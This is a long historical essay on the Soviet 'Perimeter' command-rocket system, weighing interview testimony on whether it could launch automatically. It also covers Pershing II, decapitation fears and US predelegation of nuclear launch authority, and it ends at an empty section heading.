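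Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed such a trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors, for use if the leadership was dead or could not communicate. His institute's director and the Party secretary responsible for the military industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev turned it down. According to Surikov, Korobushin, who told Hines that a fully automatic system existed, had persuaded Akhromeev to reject the trigger, and nobody ever built it.

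Danilevich's testimony is unclear, although it is usually cited as evidence that the Soviet Union did not have an automatic system. He first told Hines that "they built" a system in which a missile, launched after seismic signs of a massive attack, gave the signal for the automatic use of the remaining weapons. When Hines remarked that in the American equivalent somebody had to push a button to launch the rocket, Danilevich agreed. Later in the same interview, he said that the Soviet side had considered and rejected a fully automatic system because it could start a nuclear war by accident. The transcript marks his words as unclear where he seems to say that nobody was putting the idea into practice.

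### What can be reconciled

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "automatic", which can mean that a machine decides to retaliate or that it carries out a person's decision. Perimeter certainly did the second. Once the command rocket had its order, it could fly, broadcast and launch missiles from their silos without any crew. Danilevich's two statements are consistent if he meant that the Soviets built a system that automated the transmission of the order and rejected one that automated the decision. Korobushin's remark about the button might refer to the missile crews, but that reading is strained because his sentence describes a system that works after every command centre is gone.

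The witnesses may also have been describing different equipment. Kataev and Surikov described sensors that launched the command rockets directly. Blair and Thompson described a manned bunker that collected the evidence and sent orders to the rockets. If the General Staff rejected the direct trigger and kept the bunker, Surikov, Danilevich and Yarynich were all telling the truth. Surikov worked for the missile industry and Korobushin for the armed forces, so Surikov may have meant that the military never adopted his institute's design.

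The 2001 chapter describes another automatic design that planners rejected. Leaders would have activated Perimeter's command post in advance, and the command rockets would have launched if no order to stop arrived within a set time. A leader who received a doubtful warning could have started the countdown, then cancelled the launch if the warning proved false. In Thompson's sequence, the system switches off after a quiet hour if the telephone line is working, whereas the rejected design would have launched even if a broken line was the only reason no stop order arrived. According to the chapter, the planners recognised that they might be unable to stop the process once it had begun, and "by all indications" they never deployed it.

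Soviet documents are better evidence on this point than people's recollections. Podvig reports that they describe a 1980s proposal to switch on the automatic mode during a "threatening period" and tell the adversary. The proposal did not win enough support among the leadership, and the documents show that the command system never operated this way. Someone in the chain of command would have had to assess the situation, even after losing contact with the leaders.

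This evidence only partly contradicts Korobushin. He said that the system was off and that leaders would turn it on only in a crisis, so the equipment could have existed without ever operating automatically if no crisis became bad enough. Kataev's account allows the same possibility. But Surikov and the 2001 chapter deny that the automatic trigger ever went into service, which cannot be reconciled with Korobushin's account. Hines concluded that the Soviet Union very probably deployed the command rockets and took the automatic trigger as far as a design and possibly a prototype. He could not tell whether the Soviets had fully deployed and activated the trigger.

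The most plausible conclusion is that the Soviet Union developed an automatic trigger, decided against relying on it and put a semi-automatic system into service. It is much less certain how much the duty officers could decide, and Podvig writes that the degree of their autonomy is unknown. Blair's phrase "mechanical procedures" suggests that the officers completed a sequence that machines had started, while Hoffman's "could" and Thompson's transfer of "authority" suggest that the officers may have been able to choose not to launch. If they had standing orders to fire once three lights came on, the system would have been semi-automatic in name, but they would have added little judgment. In a sealed bunker with its communications cut, they would have had few ways to notice anything the sensors had missed.

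### How reliable are the interviews?

Hines and his colleagues preferred transcripts of taped interviews to records made from notes, but they taped only one of the four interviews in which their witnesses discussed the trigger, Danilevich's. The lack of recordings matters because some of the disagreements depend on single words. Korobushin described sensors that respond to "a combination" of light, radioactivity and overpressure, while Kataev's list joins the signs with "or". A system that required a combination of signs would ignore an earthquake, but one that required only a single sign might not. The notes were in English and the conversations in Russian, so nobody can tell whether the two men described different systems or the note-taker chose different words.

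The witnesses were not fully independent either. Korobushin gave his interview in Kataev's office, and Kataev took part in it. Six months later Kataev gave his own, similar account. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, write that "several" interviewees said the automatic trigger was deployed. Of the four witnesses here, only Korobushin and Kataev said so, and Kataev had already heard Korobushin's account. Hines tried to question people separately, but he sometimes had to include those who had arranged a meeting. He also asked Danilevich about an automatic "Dead Hand" four days after hearing about it from Korobushin, so Danilevich was responding to someone else's description.

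The most senior of these men did not necessarily know the most. General Iurii Kirshin, who had headed the General Staff's strategy department, told Hines that Danilevich would be among the people in the armed forces best informed about strategy. He considered Korobushin very knowledgeable technically but thought he might not know the reasoning behind his orders. That makes Danilevich the better witness on whether leaders wanted an automatic system, and Korobushin the better one on what the Rocket Forces had installed. But Korobushin's account of the equipment conflicts with Surikov's.

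Akhromeev was the person best placed to settle that conflict, but he killed himself in 1991, more than a year before Korobushin first mentioned Dead Hand. In the second of his two interviews with Hines, he said that in the early 1970s the General Staff had set out to gain absolute control over nuclear weapons and prevent their unauthorised use. A man with that priority might well have rejected a sensor trigger, but the remark does not show that he did. Hines and his colleagues infer that the decision came after 6 September 1984, when Akhromeev became chief of the General Staff. This would put it close to the November test and shortly before Perimeter entered service.

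An official could honestly deny that a secret system existed if he had never been told about it, so denials are limited evidence. Yuli Kvitsinsky, who led the Soviet arms negotiators when the military was creating Perimeter, told Thompson that nobody had ever informed him of it. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former space official, and Vitali Tsygichko, a defence adviser, confirmed to Thompson that the system existed, but most of his questions in Russia met with refusals.

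Hines failed to get useful documents from the Central Committee and defence ministry archives for the years after 1960, so he could not check the interviews against decisions made at the time. Later accounts are only a partial check. The 2001 chapter reports that almost no information about the Russian command system is available and relies heavily on earlier work by Blair and Yarynich, so its agreement with them that a person gave the order adds little independent support. The documents that Podvig describes are therefore especially valuable, although he calls the record they come from fragmentary and incomplete.

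### Perimeter's present status

Official Russian statements confirm that Perimeter remained in service after the Soviet collapse but give few details. According to Ryabikhin, General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that the system existed and was still on combat duty. The defence ministry's website describes it as an automated complex for managing a massive retaliatory strike. The word "automated" leaves open whether the system gives the launch order itself or only relays a human order.

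Specialists outside the government have mostly described a backup communications system under human control. According to the 2001 chapter, people at the central or a reserve command post could order the command rockets to launch under the regular retaliation procedure. The chapter raises the possibility that a guaranteed launch is instead a function of a deep command centre under Yamantau mountain. In 2025 Podvig wrote that Russian procedures may differ in some respects from Soviet ones, although he expected the basic operations to have stayed the same.

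Russia has also been modernising the ordinary command system that Perimeter backs up. Ryabikhin describes a new generation of equipment, due to enter service after 2016, that can send orders directly to individual missile launchers. This would let the main system bypass intermediate command posts, as Perimeter can. It would not replace Perimeter's other function of passing on authority when nobody is left to use the main system.

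Claims that Perimeter has become more capable or more automatic have much weaker support. Viktor Yesin, a retired general who warned in 2018 about American missiles in Europe, said that the system was functioning and had been improved, but Warrior Maven points out that it is unclear what he meant by "functioning" or "improved". Ryabikhin repeats a claim that artificial intelligence software runs the central part of Perimeter and monitors many kinds of data from its own sensors, but he calls the claim unconfirmed and writes that the system's characteristics and capabilities are unknown. The claim could have originated from software that combines sensor readings under fixed rules, which engineers would not now call AI.

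## Was fear of decapitation the reason Perimeter was built?

Fear of losing the leadership was probably one reason for Perimeter from the beginning, but the two American moves that writers most often blame came too late to have started it. The Soviet government ordered the command rocket in 1974. In 1980, President Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which made Soviet command posts and leaders prominent American targets. The first Pershing II missiles reached West Germany in late 1983. At most, these moves could have sped up the work or changed what the Soviets built around the rocket.

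David Hoffman made the stronger case in a 2009 interview with the American political blog Daily Kos. He said that Soviet leaders began to fear decapitation in the late 1970s, while NATO was preparing to bring Pershing II to Europe, that Directive 59 gave them more reason to fear it, and that they built Perimeter in response. Hoffman had been the *Washington Post*'s Moscow bureau chief and had obtained the papers of Vitalii Kataev, the Central Committee adviser who described the automatic trigger to Hines.

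### The threat as Moscow saw it

Carter signed the directive on 25 July 1980. It stayed secret until the National Security Archive published an almost complete text in *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012). If the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons, the United States was to aim its first response mainly at "military and control targets", which included nuclear forces and military command posts. Planners also had to prepare attacks on the "political control system". A president could order these attacks at once, or hold them back until later in the war so that there were still Soviet political leaders to negotiate with.

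Soviet leaders saw a cruder version of the directive in the newspapers. The *Boston Globe* broke the story on 3 August 1980, and the press reported that the new policy gave priority to military and leadership targets. Hoffman, citing top Pentagon officials, says the government deliberately leaked the part about targeting leaders. A White House chronology records briefings for reporters at the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, but these do not show who gave the *Globe* its story.

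American officials disagreed about how much the directive changed. Targeting guidance that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger signed in April 1974 already included political and military leaders. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, told colleagues in 1979 that he was not proposing a big change, while the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, called the directive fundamentally different from earlier policy. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, had not seen the text, but he warned in September 1980 that the reported emphasis on leaders and command posts could "only increase Soviet perceptions of vulnerability". General Korobushin dismissed the directive as futile, but he told Hines and colleagues that it had influenced the General Staff's perceptions.

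Pershing II seemed to supply a weapon for this policy. In December 1979, NATO decided to station 108 of the missiles in West Germany and 464 slower cruise missiles in several countries. It was responding to the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit any point in Western Europe from Soviet territory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. NATO's own nuclear forces in Europe could not easily reach the Soviet Union. Mentzer, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes Pershing II as fast and highly accurate, with a warhead that steered itself towards the target at the end of its flight.

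In public, Soviet officials complained mostly about the military balance. CSIS's *Pershing 2* quotes the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, who spoke of upsetting an "approximate equilibrium of forces". In the CIA's *Answer on Pershing II* (1982), a confidential memo to the agency's acting director, a CIA official argued that Soviet complaints about range and flight time were partly a cover for concern about Pershing II's ability to destroy hardened targets, such as buried command centres. If it could destroy them, the Soviet investment in those bunkers would have been "in effect, wasted". He added that Soviet leaders might connect Pershing II with Directive 59 and the MX, a new American long-range missile, and imagine a crippling first strike.

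The memo is a CIA official's guess about Soviet thinking. But he wrote it in December 1982, more than a decade before Blair's article made Perimeter public, so he was not looking for a motive to explain a system he already knew about. He may have overrated the missile. According to Wikipedia's *Pershing II*, the United States had cancelled its hard-target capability and the warhead designed for it in 1980. However, he based his judgment on the missile's accuracy and yield, which might still have been enough against shallower bunkers, and a cautious Soviet planner is unlikely to have relied on an American cancellation.

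#### Could it reach Moscow?

Pershing II had a nominal range of 1,800 km, about 200 km too short to reach Moscow from its bases in south-western Germany. However, the CIA official noted that the contractor had originally claimed a potential range of 2,500 km, enough to reach Moscow and some sites up to the Urals, and that the Soviets knew this.

Kataev told Hines that the missiles' only possible targets were the leaders in Moscow, because Pershing II could not reach most Soviet missiles. The small number of Pershings partly supports him. 108 single-warhead missiles could not have disarmed a country with well over a thousand long-range missiles in silos, so a suspicious official would look for a smaller set of targets. But the leaders were not the only possible targets. Even with a range of 1,800 km, Pershing II could hit the missile fields in western and southern Ukraine, and the CIA official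 also listed warhead stores among its possible targets. Kataev's argument also depends on the disputed longer range, because at 1,800 km the missile could not have reached Moscow.

Kataev's remark is better evidence of what the Soviets believed than of what the Americans intended. He also complained that NATO would have to launch the Pershings early in a war because they might fall into Warsaw Pact hands. He called this "extremely destabilizing".

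### How many minutes did the leaders have?

Korobushin gave Hines enough figures to work out how long the Soviets had to respond. Soviet satellites detected an American long-range missile about 30 minutes before it landed. The Soviets considered the attack confirmed only once radar had established the missile's path, about 14 minutes before impact. An order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site from Moscow, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. Korobushin thought this left more than enough time even if the leaders took over ten minutes to decide.

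The CIA official estimated that a Pershing II would become visible to sites on the Polish-Soviet border 8 to 10 minutes before impact. The table applies Korobushin's other figures to that warning time.

| | Missile from the United States | Pershing II, 10 minutes' warning | Pershing II, 8 minutes' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detection before impact | About 30 min, by satellite | 10 min, by radar | 8 min, by radar |
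| Confirmation before impact | About 14 min | Less than 10 min | Less than 8 min |
| Sending the order and readying the missiles | 1 min 13 s | 1 min 13 s | 1 min 13 s |
| Time left for a decision | 12 min 47 s after confirmation | At most 8 min 47 s | At most 6 min 47 s |
| If leaders take 10 minutes | 2 min 47 s to spare | At least 1 min 13 s too late | At least 3 min 13 s too late |

The Pershing columns overstate the time available, because they allow no time for checking the radar signal. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, Soviet satellites watched for launches from the United States and from certain parts of the oceans. When a warning came from radar alone, the system could require stricter proof and track the target for longer. Finding and connecting the leaders also took time. The CIA official concluded that 8 to 10 minutes of warning was "essentially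 useless" to the Soviet Union.

Hoffman says the Kremlin feared a missile flight of perhaps six to ten minutes. The six-minute figure was probably too low. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile on the path that needs the least energy takes √(2*R*/*g*) to travel a distance *R*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For 2,000 km, that is nearly 11 minutes. A missile powerful enough to fly 2,500 km could reach Moscow from 2,000 km away in about seven and a half minutes by taking a lower, faster path. Still, a leadership that believed the six-minute figure would have planned on having less than five minutes to decide.

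Moscow already faced short warning times before 1983. American submarines in the Norwegian Sea could hit the city almost as quickly as a Pershing II could, though less accurately. Pershing II added the accuracy needed to threaten bunkers, and it was based in fixed territory that Soviet officials could see on a map.

The deadline in the table applies only to the leaders. If the United States had launched Pershings at Moscow and long-range missiles at Soviet silos in the same minute, the leaders would have been killed nearly 20 minutes before the silos were hit. During that time, most of the Soviet arsenal would have been intact and ready to fire, but nobody in Moscow would have been left to give the order. An officer in a bunker elsewhere could have ordered the launch if he had the authority, which is why Perimeter looks so much like a response to Pershing II.

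### The order of events

The most exact dates come from *System "Perimeter"*, an unsigned article on the military website Military Review. The following table lists them alongside the American and NATO moves and the dates given by Hines's witnesses.

| Date | Soviet programme | American or NATO move |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | First design work on command rockets | The United States already has a command rocket |
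| April 1974 | | Secret guidance lists political and military leaders as targets |
| 30 August 1974 | Government decree orders the command rocket | |
| December 1975 | Designers present a preliminary design | |
| 1977 | Korobushin's date for a system that could order launches | |
| December 1979 | First successful flight of a command rocket, on the 26th | NATO decides to deploy Pershing II |
| July–August 1980 | | Carter signs Directive 59 and the press reports it |
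| March 1982 | Work on the command rocket ends | |
| Late 1983 | | First Pershing IIs arrive in West Germany |
| November 1984 | A command rocket launches an SS-18 | |
| January 1985 | Perimeter goes on combat duty | |

The article gives the peak altitude of a 4,500 km rocket flight as about 4,000 metres, where the writer must have meant kilometres. It also says in one place that the Soviets introduced Perimeter in 1983 and in another that duty began in 1985. But the general sequence does not depend on this article, since the dates that Kataev and Korobushin gave also fall before NATO's decision.

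That order of events rules out Pershing II and Directive 59 as the origin of the command rocket. The first successful flight came two weeks after NATO's decision, so the Soviets must have been preparing it for years. The American guidance of April 1974 probably didn't prompt the Soviet decree four months later, because the guidance was secret and Soviet designers had already been working on the idea for close to a decade.

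The dates are much weaker evidence about the rest of Perimeter. They apply to a rocket carrying a radio, which the Soviets could have wanted simply as a backup channel. Nobody has dated the decision to add explosion sensors, or the decision to let officers in a bunker order retaliation once they lost contact with the leadership. These parts of Perimeter answer the threat of decapitation most directly, and the Soviets may have added them in the early 1980s. According to Hoffman, Yarynich worked on the system in its last phase, in 1984. The proposal to switch on an automatic mode in a "threatening period" and tell the adversary about it also dates from the 1980s. Telling the adversary would have made sense only as a way to deter an attack on the leadership.

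Pershing II did not start the Perimeter programme, though it may have intensified it, and there is little sign of a rush. More than ten years passed between the decree and Perimeter's entry into combat duty, including nearly three after work on the rocket had ended. If Soviet leaders treated Perimeter as urgent protection against the Pershing II missiles due in late 1983, it was more than a year late.

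Soviet decisions after the threat receded support the same conclusion. A 1987 treaty removed Pershing II from Europe, but in December 1990, according to Military Review, the Soviet Union put a modernised command rocket on duty, based on the newer Topol missile, and it kept the older rockets until 1995. The military may simply have been reluctant to give up a system it had paid for. But since the Soviet Union modernised its backup after the treaty, Pershing II was probably not its only reason for wanting one.

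### Other explanations

#### Weak early warning

Poor warning explains the early dates better than Pershing II does. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes a network made up mainly of radars and satellites, which the Soviets built to warn their strategic forces of a missile attack. Because the satellites did not cover every launch site, leaders could not count on both kinds of sensor confirming an attack before it arrived. They needed a way to retaliate after the first warheads had landed, whichever missiles carried them.

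The slowness of early Soviet missiles created the same need. Korobushin recalled that one took 20 minutes to get ready, longer than the 14 minutes that remained after radar confirmation. Burr and Savranskaya report that in the late 1960s, political leaders pressed the military and industry to make retaliation possible by hardening the silos and improving warning and command, including with command rockets. The Soviet Union did not acquire missiles quick enough to launch during an attack until the mid-1970s, so when the government ordered the command rocket in 1974, the country's ability to launch its missiles before they were hit was still new or incomplete.

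Poor warning was one of the reasons to fear decapitation, rather than a competing explanation for Perimeter. The Soviet command system was highly centralised, and *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* notes that the loss of the leaders and the central command post could have prevented retaliation. Soviet planners also turned to reserve command posts, including mobile ones on aircraft and trains, and began a very deep one under Yamantau mountain. They were trying to solve the general problem of surviving a first strike, and Pershing II made that problem worse.

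#### Imitation

Korobushin himself cited an American model for the Soviet system. He told Hines that the United States had developed flying command posts that used the president's recorded voice to activate launch commands, and that in 1977 the Soviets had developed "a similar but better system". The designation he gave, L-492, resembles 494L, the American programme name for a command rocket that did carry a recorded message. He may have confused the flying command posts with the rocket.

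Copying the Americans could explain why Soviet engineers chose a rocket with a transmitter, but not why their government wanted one, unless it shared Washington's fear that an attack would silence its leaders. Military Review attributes the Soviet design to the enemy's electronic countermeasures and the likely loss of command posts to a first strike. The sensor-and-bunker arrangement was also not a simple copy, because the Americans gave conditional authority to an airborne general and did not use machines to establish whether the conditions held.

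#### The missile industry

According to Hines, Soviet nuclear force building was "relatively unresponsive" to American actions and declarations, and the defence industry decisively influenced it. Burr and Savranskaya describe design bureaus that built several missiles for the same job and delivered weapons the armed services had not asked for. If Perimeter also originated with the defence industry, an American threat would mainly have justified work the industry already wanted to do.

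Perimeter certainly gave the defense industry work. The Yuzhnoye design bureau adapted one of its missiles as the first command rocket, and every missile launcher and command post in the Rocket Forces needed new receiving equipment. But Hines's finding concerns the kinds and quantities of missiles more than the command system, and command rockets do not need to be built in large numbers. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not persuaded that the industry decided even the number of missiles. Surikov said that the General Staff rejected the sensor trigger his institute had designed, so the industry apparently did not get its way on the most sensitive part of the project.

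#### Ailing leaders

Illness, as well as death, may leave a leader unable to give an order within minutes. Leonid Brezhnev's health was failing from the early 1970s. During an exercise in 1972, he heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. When asked to press a button, he trembled and wanted his defence minister to confirm that it was "definitely an exercise". Burr and Savranskaya write that a massive stroke in January 1976 left him totally inactive. His successors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, were ill for much of their time in office and died in 1984 and 1985.

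Perimeter would have suited leaders in poor health because it let a leader give permission early in a crisis, with advisers around him, and did not require him to be alert when the missiles came. The leaders' decline fits the timing of Perimeter at least as well as Pershing II does. However, the decree came before Brezhnev's stroke, and none of the witnesses to Perimeter gave his health as a motive. Soviet officials would have been unlikely to write such a reason down, so this explanation remains plausible but almost impossible to test.

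### Did Moscow think war was coming?

If Soviet leaders expected an American attack in the early 1980s, they had a strong reason to finish Perimeter quickly. The best-known account of this war scare came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who defected to Britain. He described an intelligence alert called RIaN, the Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack". The men Hines and his colleagues interviewed disagreed about how serious the fear was.

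Marshal Akhromeev, first deputy chief of the General Staff for most of the period, told Hines and colleagues that "War was not considered imminent" and called Gordievsky's story a self-serving falsification. He argued that Gordievsky could not have known what the military believed, because the General Staff would not have shared such secrets with a KGB officer, especially one about to leave for an embassy in the West.

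General Gelii Batenin, who worked for Akhromeev during those years, remembered them differently. He said in 1993 that he was very familiar with RIaN, that the General Staff had worked unusually long hours, and that he could recall no period more tense since the Cuban crisis of 1962. Kataev described the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" in which his Central Committee department organised night shifts so that somebody was always on duty. Korobushin said that all American actions had pointed towards an attack.

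Akhromeev's argument weakens Gordievsky's testimony but not the accounts of these three men, who did not get their impressions from Gordievsky. When Hines suggested to Batenin that Soviet officials thought an attack highly probable, Batenin confirmed the tension but not the probability. An officer can work late for months because he thinks war has become more likely, without expecting it that week. Akhromeev's denial and Batenin's memory are therefore compatible if "imminent" has its ordinary meaning. Both men had reasons to shade their accounts. Akhromeev had the General Staff's reputation for calm judgment to protect, and Batenin was answering an American researcher in Virginia after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

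Korobushin, the general responsible for command equipment, listed more Minuteman missiles, missiles with several warheads each, and flying command posts as reasons for fearing an attack. Most of these went back to the 1970s, and he seems to have worried about American strategic forces as a whole. Kataev, the political adviser, brought up Pershing II later in the same conversation, and seems to have been more worried about this new missile in Germany.

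Records from the time support Kataev's account of the missile. Hoffman examined the 1983 agendas of the Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised arms production. In the third quarter, he found about twenty meetings on the coming Pershing II deployment and none on the "Star Wars" missile defence plan, which President Reagan had announced in March. This is good evidence that Pershing II preoccupied senior officials, but not that they expected war. Hoffman does not say that any of the meetings dealt with Perimeter, and work on its command rocket had ended more than a year earlier.

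Fear of decapitation could also lead to plans for a preemptive strike rather than a backup system. Batenin said that if the Soviet military had detected NATO preparing to fire nuclear weapons in Europe, it would have wanted to hit NATO's launchers and control systems first, with nuclear weapons. Pershing II was an obvious target. Soviet planners who worried about losing their command posts were thus preparing to attack NATO's command systems.

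### Did Perimeter make a false alarm less dangerous?

Perimeter's defenders say it reduced the pressure on leaders who received a warning they could not check. In Hoffman's version, a Soviet leader with six or ten minutes to respond could switch on the system instead of ordering a launch.

According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, one aim of the automatic countdown that the designers later rejected was to let leaders cancel the order if a signal proved false. This is the best evidence that reassurance was a purpose of the system and not just a justification that Yarynich and his colleagues thought of afterwards.

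There is no evidence that the reassurance worked. Nobody has described a Soviet or Russian leader waiting because Perimeter existed. In the most famous false alarm of the period, in September 1983, the satellite warning system reported American missiles in flight, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. Perimeter played no part in this because it did not go on combat duty until more than a year later. The Soviet military also spent heavily on being able to fire quickly. Korobushin said that its main objective was a system that could launch as soon as it detected an attack, and he asked why else it would have spent "billions of rubles" on such sophisticated controls.

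A dispute over a Soviet term makes the claim harder to judge. Korobushin called the planned response *otvetno-vstrechnyi udar*, a "retaliatory-meeting strike", which Western writers usually translate as launch on warning. Gennady Khromov, who worked for the Military-Industrial Commission from the 1960s, insisted that the term meant a launch after the first warheads had exploded on Soviet territory, while others were still on their way. He said the Soviet Union never relied on warning alone. If Khromov was right, a false alarm alone could not have led to a launch, with or without Perimeter. Other accounts contradict him. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes launch on warning as one of the main options and says that leaders could give the order once satellites and radar had signalled an attack.

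Whatever the formal rule, Akhromeev doubted that Soviet leaders could decide fast enough to do anything except respond after being hit. On this view, the leaders had to be prepared to wait, and Perimeter reduced the risk that waiting would result in no retaliation. It would have helped most against Pershing II missiles, which left no time to do anything else. But a leader who switched on the system after every doubtful warning would have risked a false trigger each time.

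Hoffman and Yarynich thought the Soviet government made a dangerous mistake by keeping Perimeter secret. American officials kept planning attacks on Soviet command posts under Directive 59 and its successor without knowing that such attacks might set off the retaliation they were meant to disrupt. Hoffman could not establish why the Soviets said nothing, but he suspects they feared the Americans would find and target the system.

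### How much of the argument survives

The Soviet case supports the claim that a state which fears for its command system will look for a way to retaliate without its leaders. Soviet planners believed that a first strike could stop Moscow from giving orders, and they could not rely on their warning system. They therefore arranged for officers in a bunker to act if the leaders had given permission and could then no longer be reached. The chronology rules out only the simple claim that one American directive and one American missile led to Perimeter. Pershing II may well have affected the terms on which authority passed to the bunker, but showing this would require a dated Soviet decision on those terms.

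The case supports the further claim, that more fear leads to looser control, much less. By most accounts, Soviet anxiety about decapitation was greatest between 1980 and 1984. In roughly the same years, or shortly afterwards, the General Staff rejected the sensor trigger and the leadership declined to adopt an automatic mode for threatening periods. They kept a person in the bunker even though Pershing missiles could reach Soviet territory within minutes and they had a working design for automatic retaliation.

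## Have other nuclear states responded in the same way?

The United States, Britain, Pakistan and China have had reason to fear that an attack would kill their leaders, or cut them off, before they could order retaliation. The American and British governments arranged in writing for officers to act if their leaders could not. Pakistani officials deny having done so, though outsiders suspect Pakistan would in a war. China's leaders kept the decision to themselves for decades despite having a small and vulnerable force, and China now seems to be preparing to launch on warning. There is no public evidence that any of the four used machines to determine whether an attack had happened, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter.

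### Eisenhower's instructions

In 1948 President Truman's government reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, mainly to guard against overzealous generals. Two years later General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, made an early form of the decapitation argument when he said that senior officers had to be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington. But LeMay also wanted to be able to strike first, whether or not the president was alive. According to Feaver and Geers, he told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet bombers massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off.

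President Eisenhower had a more practical worry. According to Knight-Boyle, the United States had no efficient way to send a nuclear order from the president to the forces, and almost no early warning. In February 1956 Eisenhower asked the National Security Council whether a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack him would not use every weapon he had. Two months later, he gave air-defence forces permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. He took this first step more because air battles move quickly than because he feared decapitation.

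A broader authorisation followed in May 1957 and covered attacks in which nobody could reach the president. Officials needed more than two years to turn it into instructions that Eisenhower would accept. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how closely Eisenhower supervised the drafting. In June 1958 he objected that giving authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, expected allied governments to find out anyway and perhaps to expel American forces.

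According to the National Security Archive's account of the declassified summaries, the commanders' freedom depended on the target. They could fire without consulting anyone at incoming bombers, or at a submarine on the high seas that was about to launch missiles. If Soviet forces attacked American troops abroad, the commander first had to make every effort, short of losing his command, to reach the president. If that failed, or if he had to act at once to avert a catastrophic defeat, he could use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not automatically against Soviet territory. The head of Strategic Air Command could order an attack on the Soviet Union only if Soviet forces had attacked the United States and he could not reach the president.

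For this last step, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, much of which is still secret, required officers to confirm, by procedures the president had approved, that a nuclear attack on the United States had "in fact occurred". A radar warning was not enough. Officers also had to find that they could not reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Matching instructions required the Atlantic commander to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or a successor.

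The conditions for starting a war with the Soviet Union were strict, but looser ones applied in Europe. Burr points out that the instructions did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces abroad. If Warsaw Pact tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons before the other side had used any. He had that permission because NATO expected to lose a conventional war and planned to use nuclear weapons early, not because of fear for the president's life.

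### Johnson's revision and the end of delegation

President Kennedy inherited the instructions. In January 1961 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him in writing that an officer who came under heavy Soviet attack and could not contact the White House might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in force, and in March 1964 President Johnson approved a simplified version. That autumn Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in the presidential election, spoke publicly about the delegation, and Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson let the denial stand.

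The "Furtherance" orders in force by 1968 were more dangerous than Eisenhower's conditions suggest, because they called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China even if the attack was conventional or accidental. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) record three changes that Clark Clifford, the defence secretary, proposed on 14 October. Commanders could strike one country without the other, and on a limited scale. They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons, and they would receive two documents instead of one, the second a reference guide to nuclear agreements with allies. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the old arrangement "dangerous".

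It is unclear how the full response got into the orders. A February 1957 draft, The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (1957), had limited commanders to the necessary number of weapons and the necessary military targets. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, suggests a partial explanation. The first national war plan, drawn up in 1960, treated the Soviet Union and China as a single enemy. A later version let the president spare a particular country, but the Furtherance orders apparently included no instructions for doing so. A general standing in for a dead president would therefore have had fewer choices than the president. The revised orders widened those choices and spelled out who would inherit the authority if the commanders were unavailable.

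Nobody outside the government knows exactly when the delegation ended. Feaver and Geers cite a reported 1976 plan to revoke at least some of it. A photograph caption in Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) describes extensive delegation from Eisenhower through Reagan, which the government rolled back at the end of the Cold War. According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal authority lasted until 1992. It allowed the commander of North American air defence to use low-yield weapons to defend the United States or Canada, under severe restrictions and after repeated attempts to contact civilian leaders. The three dates are compatible if the government withdrew offensive authority first and kept a narrow defensive authority longest. Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record did not show whether any delegation survived.

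General Robert Kehler, who later led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the government had gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better communications and early warning had also reduced the benefits. This fits only loosely with the argument that states take authority back as their command systems improve. The bleakest official studies of the American command system date from 1978 to 1981. If the 1976 report is right, the government was reducing delegation just as its experts were becoming most worried about decapitation.

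The United States may have turned to launch on warning instead. By 1979 planners had added a launch-under-attack option to the war plan, and William Odom, then on the White House staff, objected that the warning systems were not good enough, according to the National Security Archive. President Reagan kept the option, partly to leave Moscow "uncertain". The order of events suggests that one policy replaced the other, though no published document describes it that way.

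Delegation could also return during a war, and a peacetime ban may not last beyond the first exchange. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes a hypothetical president who orders a small nuclear strike while hurrying to a helicopter. Fearing that communications will fail, the president authorises further strikes in advance and releases a universal code that unlocks all the missiles. Launch crews and command posts could then fire again without another presidential order. Taking the power back would mean carrying new codes to every base and submarine, which can take a day for land-based missiles and weeks for some submarines.

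### Command rockets

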